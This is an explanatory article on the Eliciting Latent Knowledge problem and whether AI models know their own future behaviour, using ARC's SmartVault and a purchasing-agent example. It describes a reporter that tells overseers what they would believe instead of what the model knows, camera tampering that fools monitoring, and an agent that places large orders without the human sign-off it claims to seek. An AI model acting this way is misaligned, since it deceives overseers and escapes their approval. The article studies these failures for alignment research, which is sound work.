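# Eliciting latent knowledge and a model's knowledge of its own policy

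## What eliciting latent knowledge asks for and what it leaves out

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including things that the people overseeing it cannot observe or check. The name comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu published in December 2021 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that does theoretical work on AI alignment (making AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend). A model that has learned to make good predictions has usually learned a great deal about the world, and much of that never shows in its outputs. If people rely on such a model to choose plans, they may approve a plan they would have rejected had they known a fact that the model knew.

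Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for training methods that might solve the problem. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*, which also describes how the main kinds of proposal would fail. ARC has since dropped most of the approaches it explored in 2021, according to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. A later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, focuses on estimating a model's behaviour from its weights, the numbers that training sets. The problem and its vocabulary are still in use, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains ELK in the original terms.

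Much of what overseers want to know about an AI system concerns the system itself, especially how it would act in conditions that never came up in training. Whether ELK covers such questions depends on what counts as knowledge. To the extent that Christiano and his co-authors settled this, they did so with a story about a diamond.

### The vault and its two reporters

The SmartVault is an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a clever robbery, so they train an AI to do it. The core of this AI is the *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether they like the predicted videos, and a second model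 learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then compares many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video the second model scores highly.

A person can follow some of these sequences, but many are too complicated, and the owners can then judge them only by the predicted video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or feeds the camera a false picture also produces a good video. Since the score depends only on the video, the search does not favor plans that keep the diamond safe over plans like these. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible but limited, because a clever enough plan might defeat any number of them. They would rather ask the AI what is happening than have people keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

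The *reporter* is a second output branch added to the predictor. It shares the computation by which the predictor works out what is happening, and uses the result to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train it is to collect cases in which people are sure of the answer, train the reporter to answer those correctly, and hope that it still answers correctly when people can no longer tell. To supply such cases, a weak AI could run the vault for a while, for instance, because any tampering it tried would be crude enough for people to spot.

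To see how this could go wrong, suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a web of variables, called nodes, with arrows that show which depends on which; given some observations, one can compute how probable each value of every other node is. The two nets may carve up the world differently. The human's might have a node for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag", while the predictor's has a node for every point in space that records what is at that point. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

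- The *direct translator* reads the predictor's own nodes and converts them into the human's terms. It goes through the points in space, finds the one where the diamond is, and reports the human description that fits.
- The *human simulator* takes from the predictor only the video and the actions. It then works out what a human would conclude from watching them, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the training cases, because people chose cases where a human who sees the video reaches the truth. Training by gradient descent adjusts a model to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how bad its outputs are. Both reporters have the same loss here, so the data cannot favour the direct translator. Even one mistake by the people who label the cases can make the data favour the human simulator, which copies the mistake while the direct translator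 does not. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*: no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback contains no errors.

The two reporters give different answers once a plan is good enough to fool a person. Suppose two futures produce the same video of a diamond on its pedestal, but in the first the diamond is there and in the second someone has hacked the camera and stolen it. The human simulator answers "Yes" both times when asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, because it works from the video, while the direct translator answers "Yes" for the first future and "No" for the second.

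*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This assumes that the AI's model contains something relevant to the question being asked, because otherwise the direct translator has nothing to translate.

### The goal, stated more exactly

An appendix to the 2021 report puts the goal in more formal terms. It starts from a model *M* that someone has trained without any regard for ELK. To solve ELK for *M* is to supply a modified model *M⁺*, with the same inputs and outputs except that, after producing everything else, it can answer a question *Q* in ordinary language. One must also supply a way of training *M⁺* that takes a similar amount of computation. The result has to satisfy three conditions:

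1. *M⁺* runs in about the same time as *M*.
2. When nobody asks it a question, *M⁺* gets about the same loss as *M*.
3. When someone asks it *Q*, it gives an answer *A* that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than some other answer *A′*.

The third condition rules out an answer *A* only if the model unambiguously knows that some other answer *A′* is better. It does not require *A* to be true, or even probable. If the model has no idea about *Q*, no such *A′* exists, so every answer meets the condition. For example, if the SmartVault has no idea what the thief's grandmother was called, it can give any name.

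The second condition prevents a developer from solving ELK by building a model that knows nothing. A predictor that could not foresee tampering would get some videos wrong, which would raise its loss. *M⁺* therefore has to keep whatever knowledge *M* needed for its low loss, and report it honestly. But a model can lack any knowledge that would not have lowered the loss and still meet all three conditions.

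The word "know" is in quotation marks because nobody has defined it. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition, so they list seven informal signs and leave the final decision to human judgment. Every method they had considered failed in some case where, in their view, nobody would seriously dispute that the model knew better. They therefore argue that a sharper definition can wait until someone finds a method that fails only in disputable cases. This seems a reasonable way to start research, but it means the informal definition has had little testing beyond the cases that inspired it.

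### Where ignorance drops out

ARC works on ELK through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a situation in which it would fail. The breaker's rules show most clearly what ELK leaves out, because a wrong answer is not enough to win. The breaker has to argue that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that it knew the answer was wrong. The model counts as understanding the question if it could predict how people would answer more or less any hypothetical question about what the words mean. The best sign that it knew is that it correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while denying that the event took place. The Alignment Research Center's call for prize entries, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, sets the same standard. The aim is honest answers to straightforward questions whose right answer is unambiguous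 "and known by the model", and failure means bad answers given "despite knowing better".

So a perfect solution would still give some false answers. Christiano and colleagues accept this for their ideal reporter, the direct translator. In one of their proposals, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then supplies the correct labels. They note that this person will occasionally find a trick that also fools the predictor, and then the direct translator will answer incorrectly. They also say that the contents of an encrypted message could stump both the direct translator and the human simulator. The direct translator can report only what the predictor knows, and ELK was not meant to add to that knowledge.

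This is a sensible place to draw the line for the diamond. Suppose the search finds a long, unreadable sequence of actions that ends with the diamond stolen and the camera showing a forged picture of it on its pedestal, and the predictor correctly predicts that video. If the predictor had modeled the theft but not the tampering with the camera, it would have predicted an empty pedestal, so it must have modeled the tampering too. In the Bayes-net version, the tampering must be reflected in the probabilities the net assigns to its nodes, or the predicted video would be different.

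Leaving out ignorance loses little in this story, because the danger arises only when the predictor has the relevant knowledge. The search favours tampering only because it makes the predicted video look good, which requires the predictor to have taken the tampering into account. If the predictor misses a theft altogether, the diamond is still gone, but that is an ordinary prediction error, and questioning can't bring out a fact the predictor doesn't have.

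Even here, a predictor can get the video right without knowing what happens to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and who will take the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has worked out the rigging, it can predict the video whatever the robber does next, so it may never work out where the diamond ends up. This doesn't harm the owners, because they can reject any plan for which the honest answer to "Does the video show what is actually happening?" is no. But the example shows that the predictor only has to work out what the video depends on.

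### Narrow questions about the outside world

Christiano and colleagues also limit the problem to what they call *narrow* elicitation. They want answers only to questions that already mean something to the human who asks, in cases where the right answer would be plain to anyone who understood what was happening. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, it has clearly been stolen. If someone replaces its atoms one at a time over many years, it is unclear whether it has been, so a breaker can't use a model that has trouble saying whether it is still the same diamond as a counterexample.

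The limit also covers explanations. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain are steering what he says. If someone asks him for a random number and he picks seven, a model may attribute this to chance, because the human had no better explanation for such choices. But if the machines also make him say that Paris is the capital of France, it is plainly false to say that he gave that answer because he learned it at school. The model may leave out events beyond human understanding, but it must not endorse the ordinary human explanation when that explanation is false.

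They see a good chance that this is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems can keep people alive and well and give them time to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. But narrow elicitation would miss some subtle harms, such as an advertisement that changes the viewer's values years later in a way the viewer could never understand. They hope to deal with those harms by other means.

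"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" favors clear cases, so it prefers questions about concrete facts. One attraction it gives for asking whether someone has tampered with the camera is that the question concerns an objective fact about the world beyond the AI, and not the AI's aims or sincerity. The owners need to understand nothing else about the AI's state of mind. The problems the paper expressly sets aside include clarifying the concept of agency and specifying counterfactuals, or what would have happened if things had been different. Its focus on concrete facts is more a preference than a rule, since its explanation of what makes an answer unambiguously wrong says only that the question is *usually* about something concrete in the world.

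### Sincere mistakes

ELK asks for honesty, which is a different standard from truth. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches the speaker's own beliefs. They add that an agent with limited knowledge can always be honest but cannot always be truthful. When the operator's trick fools the predictor, the predictor takes the diamond to be safe and the reporter passes this on, so the answer is honest but false. If the predictor instead wrongly concludes that a thief has the diamond, while the video looks normal, the human simulator will answer that the diamond is safe. That answer is true, but it is the kind ELK exists to prevent, because it contradicts what the model itself concluded.

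This makes failures of elicitation harder to establish than failures of accuracy. An overseer who eventually opens the vault can check whether the model's answer was true, but judging whether it was honest also requires knowing what the model had worked out when it answered.

### From a predictor to an agent

The SmartVault's predictor is poorly suited to questions about its own conduct. It receives the vault's actions as part of its input, and a separate search chooses those actions. It can predict what would happen if the vault took a given action, but its task doesn't require it to predict which action the vault will take.

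Christiano and colleagues chose a predictor because it makes the cleanest case, but they meant the problem to apply more widely. They write in a footnote that the problem statement carries over almost word for word to "model-free" reinforcement-learning agents, and to any other system trained by gradient descent that has picked up some "knowledge" that helps it get a low loss in training. A model-free agent has no separate predictor and search. Reward during training directly shapes its *policy*, the rule that gives a probability for each output on each input. Unlike the predictor, such an agent has behavior of its own to ask about.

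If an agent of this kind controls the vault, what it has learned about thieves and cameras is latent knowledge in the same sense as before, because it helped the agent earn its reward. We can also ask what the agent would do if a fire broke out during a robbery, when its training included some fires and some robberies but never both at once. The question is concrete, since the door would either open or stay shut. The agent's weights determine the answer, or at least the odds, because they fix a probability for every action on any input it could receive.

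The 2021 report approaches such questions only when it sketches how ELK might one day guide a powerful AI's choices. The scheme requires answers to conditional questions, such as what a person would say next week if the AI took one action now and another later. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether it is reasonable to ask this of a model. They find it plausible only because an agent that plans far ahead must already consider such possibilities, at least implicitly, and they allow that answering these counterfactual questions may require a further step beyond ELK.

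Suppose the agent in the vault is asked what it would do in a fire, which it may never have considered. It answers that it would keep the door shut, but when a fire breaks out, it opens the door. Its answer was false, but by ARC's standard this was a failure of elicitation only if the agent knew when it answered that it would open the door. It is hard to say what that knowledge would have consisted of if the agent had never been in a fire.

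## Having a policy, deriving it and representing it

The agent in the vault would respond to a fire in some way, even if nothing inside it has ever represented what it would do. Its weights fix the probability π(*a* | *x*) that its policy gives to each output *a*, even on inputs *x* that it will never receive. A *disposition* is what the policy would do under a stated condition, whether or not that condition ever occurs. *Activations*, the values that a model computes from its weights on a particular input, exist only once the model receives that input.

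A model's weights determine what it would do, but it doesn't follow that the model knows what it would do. A fact about a system's behaviour may merely be true of it, the system may be able to work the fact out, or it may already represent the fact, meaning that some feature of its computation stands for it. As a rough test of representation, some other part of the system should be able to use that feature as information about the behaviour.

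### A thermostat, a calculator and a chess program

An old mechanical thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes a circuit at 19°C. This thermostat would turn the heating on at −10°C. It can't work this out, because its only input is the present temperature, and it doesn't represent the fact either. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, was willing to ascribe beliefs even to thermostats, but a belief that the room is too cold is about the room, not the thermostat. A digital thermostat stores the number 19 and uses it to show the owner when the heating will come on, so it represents one fact about its own behaviour.

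A calculator would show 56,088 if someone keyed in 123 × 456. Until someone does, nothing in it represents that product, although the calculator can compute it. The example is slightly misleading because, for a calculator, working out what it would show and showing it are the same process. An agent that buys things would have to work out what it would do with an order without placing the order.

What a system "could work out" is also vague. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, and presumably doesn't store each of these beliefs separately. Philosophers call such beliefs implicit, and one proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) is that their content must be swiftly derivable from something the person believes explicitly. Swiftness comes in degrees, so this proposal doesn't give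 a precise cutoff. At the extreme, an agent with a copy of its own weights and unlimited time could compute any of its dispositions.

The same entry describes a chess program whose many specific strategies lead it to bring its queen out early in almost every game. The program contains no rule for doing this, nor anything from which such a rule could be quickly derived. It still has the habit, and an opponent who has watched a few games could predict it.

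Cases like this are probably the norm. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith applies the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation to neural networks. A network could choose a knight's move by looking up an explicit rule, but then it would need some way to apply the rule. If that always took another explicit rule, the regress would never end, so some parts of the network must do the right thing without looking up a rule. Smith's other example is AlphaZero, a chess system that searches through possible continuations. If it prefers one move because of a search 200 moves deep, its reasons may not be represented anywhere short of the whole system.

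Smith counts tacit representation as representation, so the tendency to bring the queen out early would also count as represented. The narrower usage requires something in the computation to stand for the fact. It preserves a distinction that matters here, between a system that only behaves in a certain way and one that also contains the information that it behaves that way.

### The purchasing agent

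Suppose a company uses an agent to buy supplies. For each order the agent computes a score *s*, and it asks a human to sign off the order when *s* is above 0. If the order is for *x* thousand pounds, the computation runs as follows:

*u* = 2 − *x*/10

*p* = max(0, *u* − 1)

*q* = max(0, 1 − *u*)

*s* = 1 + *p* − *c*·*q*

The value *u* falls as the order grows and reaches 1 at £10,000. Both *p* and *q* are rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common building block of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Only *p* is positive for orders below £10,000, and only *q* is positive for orders above it. The weight *c* sets how much *q* lowers the score. Agents A and B are identical except that *c* is 1 in A and 0 in B.

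For an order of £4,000, *u* = 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, so *p* = 0.6. Since 1 − *u* is −0.6, *q* = 0. The score is 1 + 0.6 − *c*·0 = 1.6 whatever *c* is, and both agents ask for sign-off. No order in training exceeded £10,000, so *u* never fell below 1 and *q* was always 0. Every training score therefore lay between 1 and 2, and both agents always asked.

For an order of £50,000, *u* = 2 − 5 = −3, so *p* = max(0, −4) = 0 and *q* = max(0, 4) = 4. Agent A's score is 1 + 0 − 4 = −3, and it places the order without asking. Agent B's score is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and it asks.

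| Order | *u* | *p* | *q* | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4,000 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 (asks) | 1.6 (asks) |
| £10,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (asks) | 1 (asks) |
| £15,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 (asks) | 1 (asks) |
| £20,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (does not ask) | 1 (asks) |
| £50,000 | −3 | 0 | 4 | −3 (does not ask) | 1 (asks) |

A's score equals *u* for every order. It continues down the straight line that all the training scores lay on and reaches 0 at £20,000. B's score follows the same line up to £10,000 and then stays at 1. Neither is a strange way to extend the pattern in the training scores.

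Training could not have favored either agent. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to how much the loss would change if the weight did. The loss depends on *c* only through *s*, and the derivative of *s* with respect to *c* is −*q*, which was 0 on every training order. So *c* received no gradient and kept its starting value. More generally, data that a ReLU maps to a constant contribute nothing to its training gradient, according to *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020). Two training runs that differed only in the starting value of *c* could produce A and B, with the same loss. Their activations would also match on every training order, so a reporter trained on those activations alone could not distinguish the agents.

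A does not seem to represent the fact that it would not ask at £50,000. The best candidate for such a representation is *c*, since the agents differ only in its value. But A only multiplies *c* by *q*, and no part of the agent uses it as information about large orders. *c* helps make the fact true without representing it, much as a glass's molecular structure makes the glass fragile without representing its fragility. A also cannot work the fact out, because these four lines include no way to consider an order that has not arrived.

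### What the example idealises

Suppose that someone asks each agent whether it would seek sign-off for a £50,000 order, and both answer "I always ask". The answer is true of B and false of A. The four formulas don't produce sentences, so we have to assume that each agent has an extra part that learned to describe it from its training record. Every order in that record came with a request for sign-off, so "I always ask" fits. A more capable agent might put £50,000 through its own formulas before answering, but we assume that neither agent does this.

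The gradient is also unlikely to be exactly zero in a typical language model. Many models use smoother relatives of the ReLU that can output small negative numbers, as *Revealing the Parallel Multilingual Learning within Large Language Models* (2024) points out. With one of those, *q* would rarely be exactly 0, so the training orders would slightly influence *c*. The weights inside *u* would also have to be learned, so *q* might have been active for a while early in training, before *u* settled.

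Another simplification is that there is no *weight decay*, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever the data. Weight decay would pull A's *c* towards 0. At £50,000 the score is 1 − 4*c*, so A would begin to ask at that amount once *c* fell below 0.25. If each step shrank *c* by 0.01%, that would take about 14,000 steps. But as long as *c* stayed above 0, A would still not ask when an order was large enough.

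Large models do contain units that, like *q*, stay inactive. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through OPT, a family of language models that use ReLUs. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the units they examined never activated. They could not tell whether these units can never activate or respond only to patterns too rare to have appeared in the tokens. The unit *q* is of the second kind, since it stays inactive until a large order arrives. Units may also stay inactive through most of training. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) describes a test 50,000 steps into a million-step run and concludes that further training will not use a unit that is inactive by about that point.

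The example's main point doesn't depend on ReLUs, however. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that identical training procedures can produce models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave very differently on other data. In some cases the models differed only in the random seed, the number that sets arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. They found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. For language models, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained from different seeds come to agree faster and more reliably on frequent words than on infrequent ones. This is roughly what one would expect if chance affects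 the result more where there is less training data.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a well-known case with the same structure as the purchasing agent example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. "Go to the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned the same reward throughout training.

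### A fact about an order that never comes

One might doubt that there is any fact about what A would do with a £50,000 order if nobody ever places one. Philosophers have had a similar worry about a fragile glass that never breaks. On the simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do something in a condition if and only if it would do it if that condition occurred. The entry gives three kinds of counterexample, each with a counterpart in the purchasing agent.

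A *finkish* disposition is one that the triggering condition would itself add or remove. For example, a dead electrical wire might be attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, even though it is dead now. Similarly, the company might watch for large orders and set A's *c* to 0 just before one arrives. A would then ask for sign-off if a £50,000 order came, even though with its present weights it is disposed not to.

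Packing material *masks* the fragility of a glass. The packed glass would not break if struck, but it still seems fragile. The company's software could mask A's disposition in the same way by holding every order above £20,000 until a manager has seen it. An object can also *mimic* a disposition it lacks. A polystyrene dish isn't disposed to break when struck, but it would break if someone who hated the sound heard it and tore the dish up. Agent B would mimic A if the mail server lost B's request for sign-off and the software treated the lack of a reply as approval.

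David Lewis's repair deals with the finkish cases. It requires the object to have some intrinsic property such that, if the condition occurred and the object kept the property for long enough, the condition and the property would together cause the behaviour. For a model, the obvious property to hold fixed is its weights. Some philosophers prefer to handle all these cases by stating the condition more exactly, for example as being struck *without packing*. This is fairly easy for a policy, because a policy covers only what the model outputs. What the mail server does afterwards is a question about the whole purchasing system.

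It matters which of these questions an overseer is asking. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis imagines a disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if he and it came together. We could ascribe the disposition to the disc, to Lewis or to the pair. The choice makes no difference in simple cases, but it matters in a finkish case, where the meeting might change the disc or Lewis. Similarly, a company that swaps models when large orders arrive could truthfully say that its purchasing system always asks, even though agent A on its own does not.

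A harder case is an object that would undo its own disposition. Suppose something has the microstructure of a fragile glass, but also has a property of its own that would destroy that microstructure as soon as anything struck it. The philosopher Sungho Choi denies that it is fragile, but several others disagree. A model could be similar if its weights contained both a tendency to skip sign-off and a mechanism that suppressed the tendency whenever an order was large. If we define dispositions by the policy, we agree with Choi, since only the combined output counts. But an overseer might still want to know about the suppressed tendency, because further training could remove the mechanism that suppresses it.

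Fixing the weights and the exact input leaves little doubt about the facts. A's score at *x* = 50 is −3 even if the order never arrives, just as 123 × 456 has a value even if nobody has calculated it. If a policy is random, the definite fact is a probability.

### Exact inputs and described conditions

Questions about future behaviour rarely specify an exact input. "Would you ask for sign-off on large orders?" covers a great many possible orders, and for a language model each of them could come in countless wordings, after countless earlier messages. The disposition is then usually a rate:

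rate of asking = Σ *w*(*x*) · π(ask | *x*)

The sum runs over every input *x* that fits the description, and *w*(*x*) is the weight given to each. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose "large" means above £10,000, and large orders are spread evenly up to £50,000. Agent A asks only about those below £20,000, so its rate is 25%. If nine in ten large orders were instead below £20,000, its rate would be 90% with no change in the agent itself. Agent B's rate is 100% however the orders are distributed.

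A rate may also not show what the policy does on particular inputs. An agent that had a 25% chance of asking about each large order would match A's rate under the even spread, but it would need a different remedy. A £20,000 spending limit would prevent all of A's unapproved purchases but not all of the other agent's.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed an account of this form for dispositions in general, on which an object is disposed to do something in a condition if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the fully specific cases of that condition. This explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, and why a packed glass is still fragile, because it would break in enough of the cases where it isn't packed. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it is hard to say how much weight each case deserves, or how to compare proportions of infinitely many cases.

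Experimenters with AI systems get round this by choosing the weighting themselves. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then put them in mazes with two objects. The training objective didn't constrain which one they should prefer. For each of 276 pairs, Brown and Young ran 100 episodes in generated mazes and defined an agent's preference as the fraction of episodes in which it reached each object first, or neither. When they gave each object a single score, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of held-out pairs. So agents' preferences can be consistent even where the training objective doesn't constrain them. But these fractions were measured in Brown and Young's mazes, and a different mix of mazes might give different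 ones.

The same difference affects how one questions a model about itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often language models behaved in certain ways and asked the models to predict those rates, sometimes showing them the exact test items and sometimes not. A model that hasn't seen the items has to guess both which situations the question covers and what it would do in them. Similarly, "I always ask" is true of agent A if "always" covers only orders like those in training, so the question has to name £50,000.

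### Never shown and never represented

A model may be able to represent what it would do in a condition even if that condition was missing from its training. People represent many things they have never encountered, and a model may also do so by inference. If agent A had been a language model, it might have read a company manual stating that purchasing agents handle orders above £20,000 alone. It could then have represented this fact about itself without ever having seen such an order.

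Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a language model on documents about how it was meant to behave. One set of documents explained certain cheese preferences by the value of affordability, and the other by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies further (fine-tuning) on the same examples of those cheese preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second favoured more pro-American positions on political questions, though the fine-tuning covered none of these subjects. Like A and B, the two models had the same fine-tuning data but behaved differently elsewhere. But here the earlier documents had given each model a general reason from which it could have derived its preferences about art or politics. The measured preferences can't show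 whether either model did derive them that way, or whether it represented anything about itself.

Some evidence suggests that models can describe their own tendencies without having been told about them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and that the models called themselves risk-seeking when asked. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), the models had seen examples of the behaviour but had never been trained to report it.

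Experience of a condition doesn't guarantee that a system represents its own behaviour in that condition either. The chess program could bring its queen out early in a thousand games and still contain no representation of the habit. If the purchasing agents had trained on £50,000 orders, *q* would have been 4 on each order and *c* would have received a gradient. Training could then have made both agents ask by changing *c*, which multiplies *q*, but neither agent would have gained a representation of the fact that it asks.

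## Future behaviour tested against ARC's criteria for knowledge

Agent A would not ask for sign-off on a £50,000 order, but it neither represents this fact nor has any way to work it out. Whether ELK would count that as ignorance depends on what ELK means by knowledge. The nearest thing to a definition is a list of seven informal signs that Christiano and colleagues use to judge whether a counterexample succeeds. A model *M* has received an input *x* and given the answer *A* to a question *Q*, although another answer, *A′*, is better. If *Z* is the fact that the question is about, these features together strongly suggest that *M* knew better:

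1. *Q* is unambiguously about something in the real world, *Z*, and its meaning is equally clear in all the relevant training examples.
2. *A* and *A′* are very different answers. If they are estimates of a quantity, they differ by much more than the uncertainty about it.
3. *Z* has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
4. *M* understands everything relevant about how people use language. It can predict what they would say about hypothetical cases, and it would answer *Q* correctly wherever people could judge *Z* correctly, if that lowered its loss.
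5. *Z* matters for getting a low loss. The best output depends on *Z*, and the outputs would compare very differently if *Z* had been different.
6. Some feature of *M*'s computation robustly correlates with *Z*, and this correlation is causally responsible for a lower loss.
7. On this particular input, *M*'s outputs get a much lower loss than they would if *A* were the better answer, and the same feature is the reason.

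Christiano and his co-authors wrote this list with facts like the location of a diamond in mind. They don't apply it to a model's own behaviour, so the verdicts below on questions about that behaviour are not ARC's, and ARC might dispute them.

### Three questions compared

Suppose first that a thief has taken the diamond and left the camera showing a forged picture, and the model says the diamond is in the room.

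Suppose an agent running the vault is carrying out a plan. At step two it charges a backup battery, because at step five it will cut the mains power to disable a thief's equipment. When asked what it will do at step five, it says it will leave the power on.

Finally, someone asks agent A whether it would seek sign-off on a £50,000 order, and it says it always seeks sign-off. For agents trained by reward, a lower loss means a higher reward.

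| Sign of knowledge | Is the diamond in the room? | What will you do at step five of the plan you are carrying out? | Would you ask for sign-off on a £50,000 order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear question about the world | Yes | Yes, about a future event | Doubtful, as the order may never come |
| Very different answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Observable effects that people understand | Yes | Yes, at step five | None so far |
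| Model understands the language | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Low loss depends on the fact | Yes | Yes | No |
| A feature tracks the fact and so lowers the loss | Yes | Yes, if the agent really plans ahead | No |
| The feature lowers the loss on this input | Yes, if the theft affects the video | Yes | No |

Even the diamond example doesn't easily pass every test. If the forgery is perfect, the camera shows the same picture whether or not the diamond is there, so predicting that picture gets the same loss either way. The last sign then appears only if the theft leaves some trace in the video, perhaps a flicker too faint for a person to notice. Asking whether someone has tampered with the camera avoids this problem, because without the tampering the video would have shown an empty pedestal.

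The question about step five does well because correctly predicting its own later action helps the agent choose what to do now. Charging the battery takes time that the agent could have spent locking doors, and is worth doing only if the agent will later cut the power.

### Why the sign-off question fails

Nothing comparable is true of agent A. Changing *c*, the only weight that differs between it and agent B, does not change the training loss. The best action for every training order was the same whether or not the agent would ask at £50,000. A feature that tracked this disposition would therefore never have been useful, so training did not favour one.

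*c* meets only half of what the sixth sign requires. It correlates with the disposition, so anyone who could read *c* could tell whether the agent would ask, but this correlation has never lowered the loss.

If training had included £50,000 orders and penalised agents that didn't ask, it would have lowered *c* until agent A asked. On a loose reading of ARC's criteria, *c* would then be a feature that correlates with asking and is responsible for a lower loss, so the agent would know that it asks. This seems wrong, because *c* would lower the loss only by making the agent ask.

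A model's behaviour depends on what the model computes, so a feature that correlates with the behaviour may simply be its cause. The diamond doesn't raise this problem, because it would be gone whatever the predictor computed. For questions about the model itself, it therefore seems reasonable to also require that the feature help with something other than the behaviour it tracks. The vault agent meets this stricter test if a feature that represents cutting the power at step five leads it to charge the battery at step two.

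Agent A's disposition has also had no observable effects, since A and B made the same requests throughout training. People understand what effect the disposition would have if a large order came, but that gives the agent no evidence about how it would act.

The last three signs in the list all concern the loss, so A's failure on all of them should count as one piece of evidence, not three. The doubt about whether the question is clear is separate and much weaker. The amount is exact and A's weights determine what it would do, but the question is about what would happen if an order came, and ARC set aside the task of specifying counterfactuals.

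### The planning exception

An agent that plans over a long horizon has to predict some of its own later choices, because the value of what it does now depends on them. It therefore represents part of its future behaviour. Christiano and colleagues assume this in their 2021 report when they discuss how ELK might guide a powerful AI. They suppose that the AI compares many possible worlds, and that to predict them it may imagine future copies of itself making similar comparisons. An AI that seeks resources must do something similar, because the resources are for later copies of itself, which may gather more for still later copies.

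According to a footnote, the AI would probably make these predictions using heuristics that predict some features of a possible world without working out the rest. It might predict that its later self will open a door, but not how. The question "Which tool will you use?" would then have a true answer that the AI doesn't yet know.

Some of the best evidence that agents represent their later actions comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned to play without a built-in model of how the game works. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the agent's activations to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next step onto it and which way it would next push a box off it. These probes did far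 better than probes trained on the raw board, which suggests that the agent, rather than the probes, had worked out its later moves.

Bush and his co-authors then edited the activations in puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probes' pattern for never going that way to the squares of the short route, and a single pattern for the move that starts the long route. Edits to the agent's last layer made it solve the puzzle by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. When the routes were for pushing a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Each edit included the first move of the long route, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of later moves. But in their examples the rest of the decoded plan also changed to fit the new route, as one would expect if the agent were using it to plan.

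In some puzzles the agent began with one plan and switched to another after apparently finding that the first would not work. An agent's representation of what it will do at step five can therefore be wrong. If it reported the plan it had at the time, its answer would be honest but false.

Language models show some of the same signs of planning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that, at the end of a couplet's first line, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for candidate rhyme words, and that these features shape the second line. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for such planning in three families of open models. Signs of it emerged in all three as the models got larger, though the strength of these signs varied a lot.

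In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the question about step five. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B move through mazes written as text, and trained decoders to predict its moves from its activations. Using activations from just after the model had reasoned, the best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time. Using activations from before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

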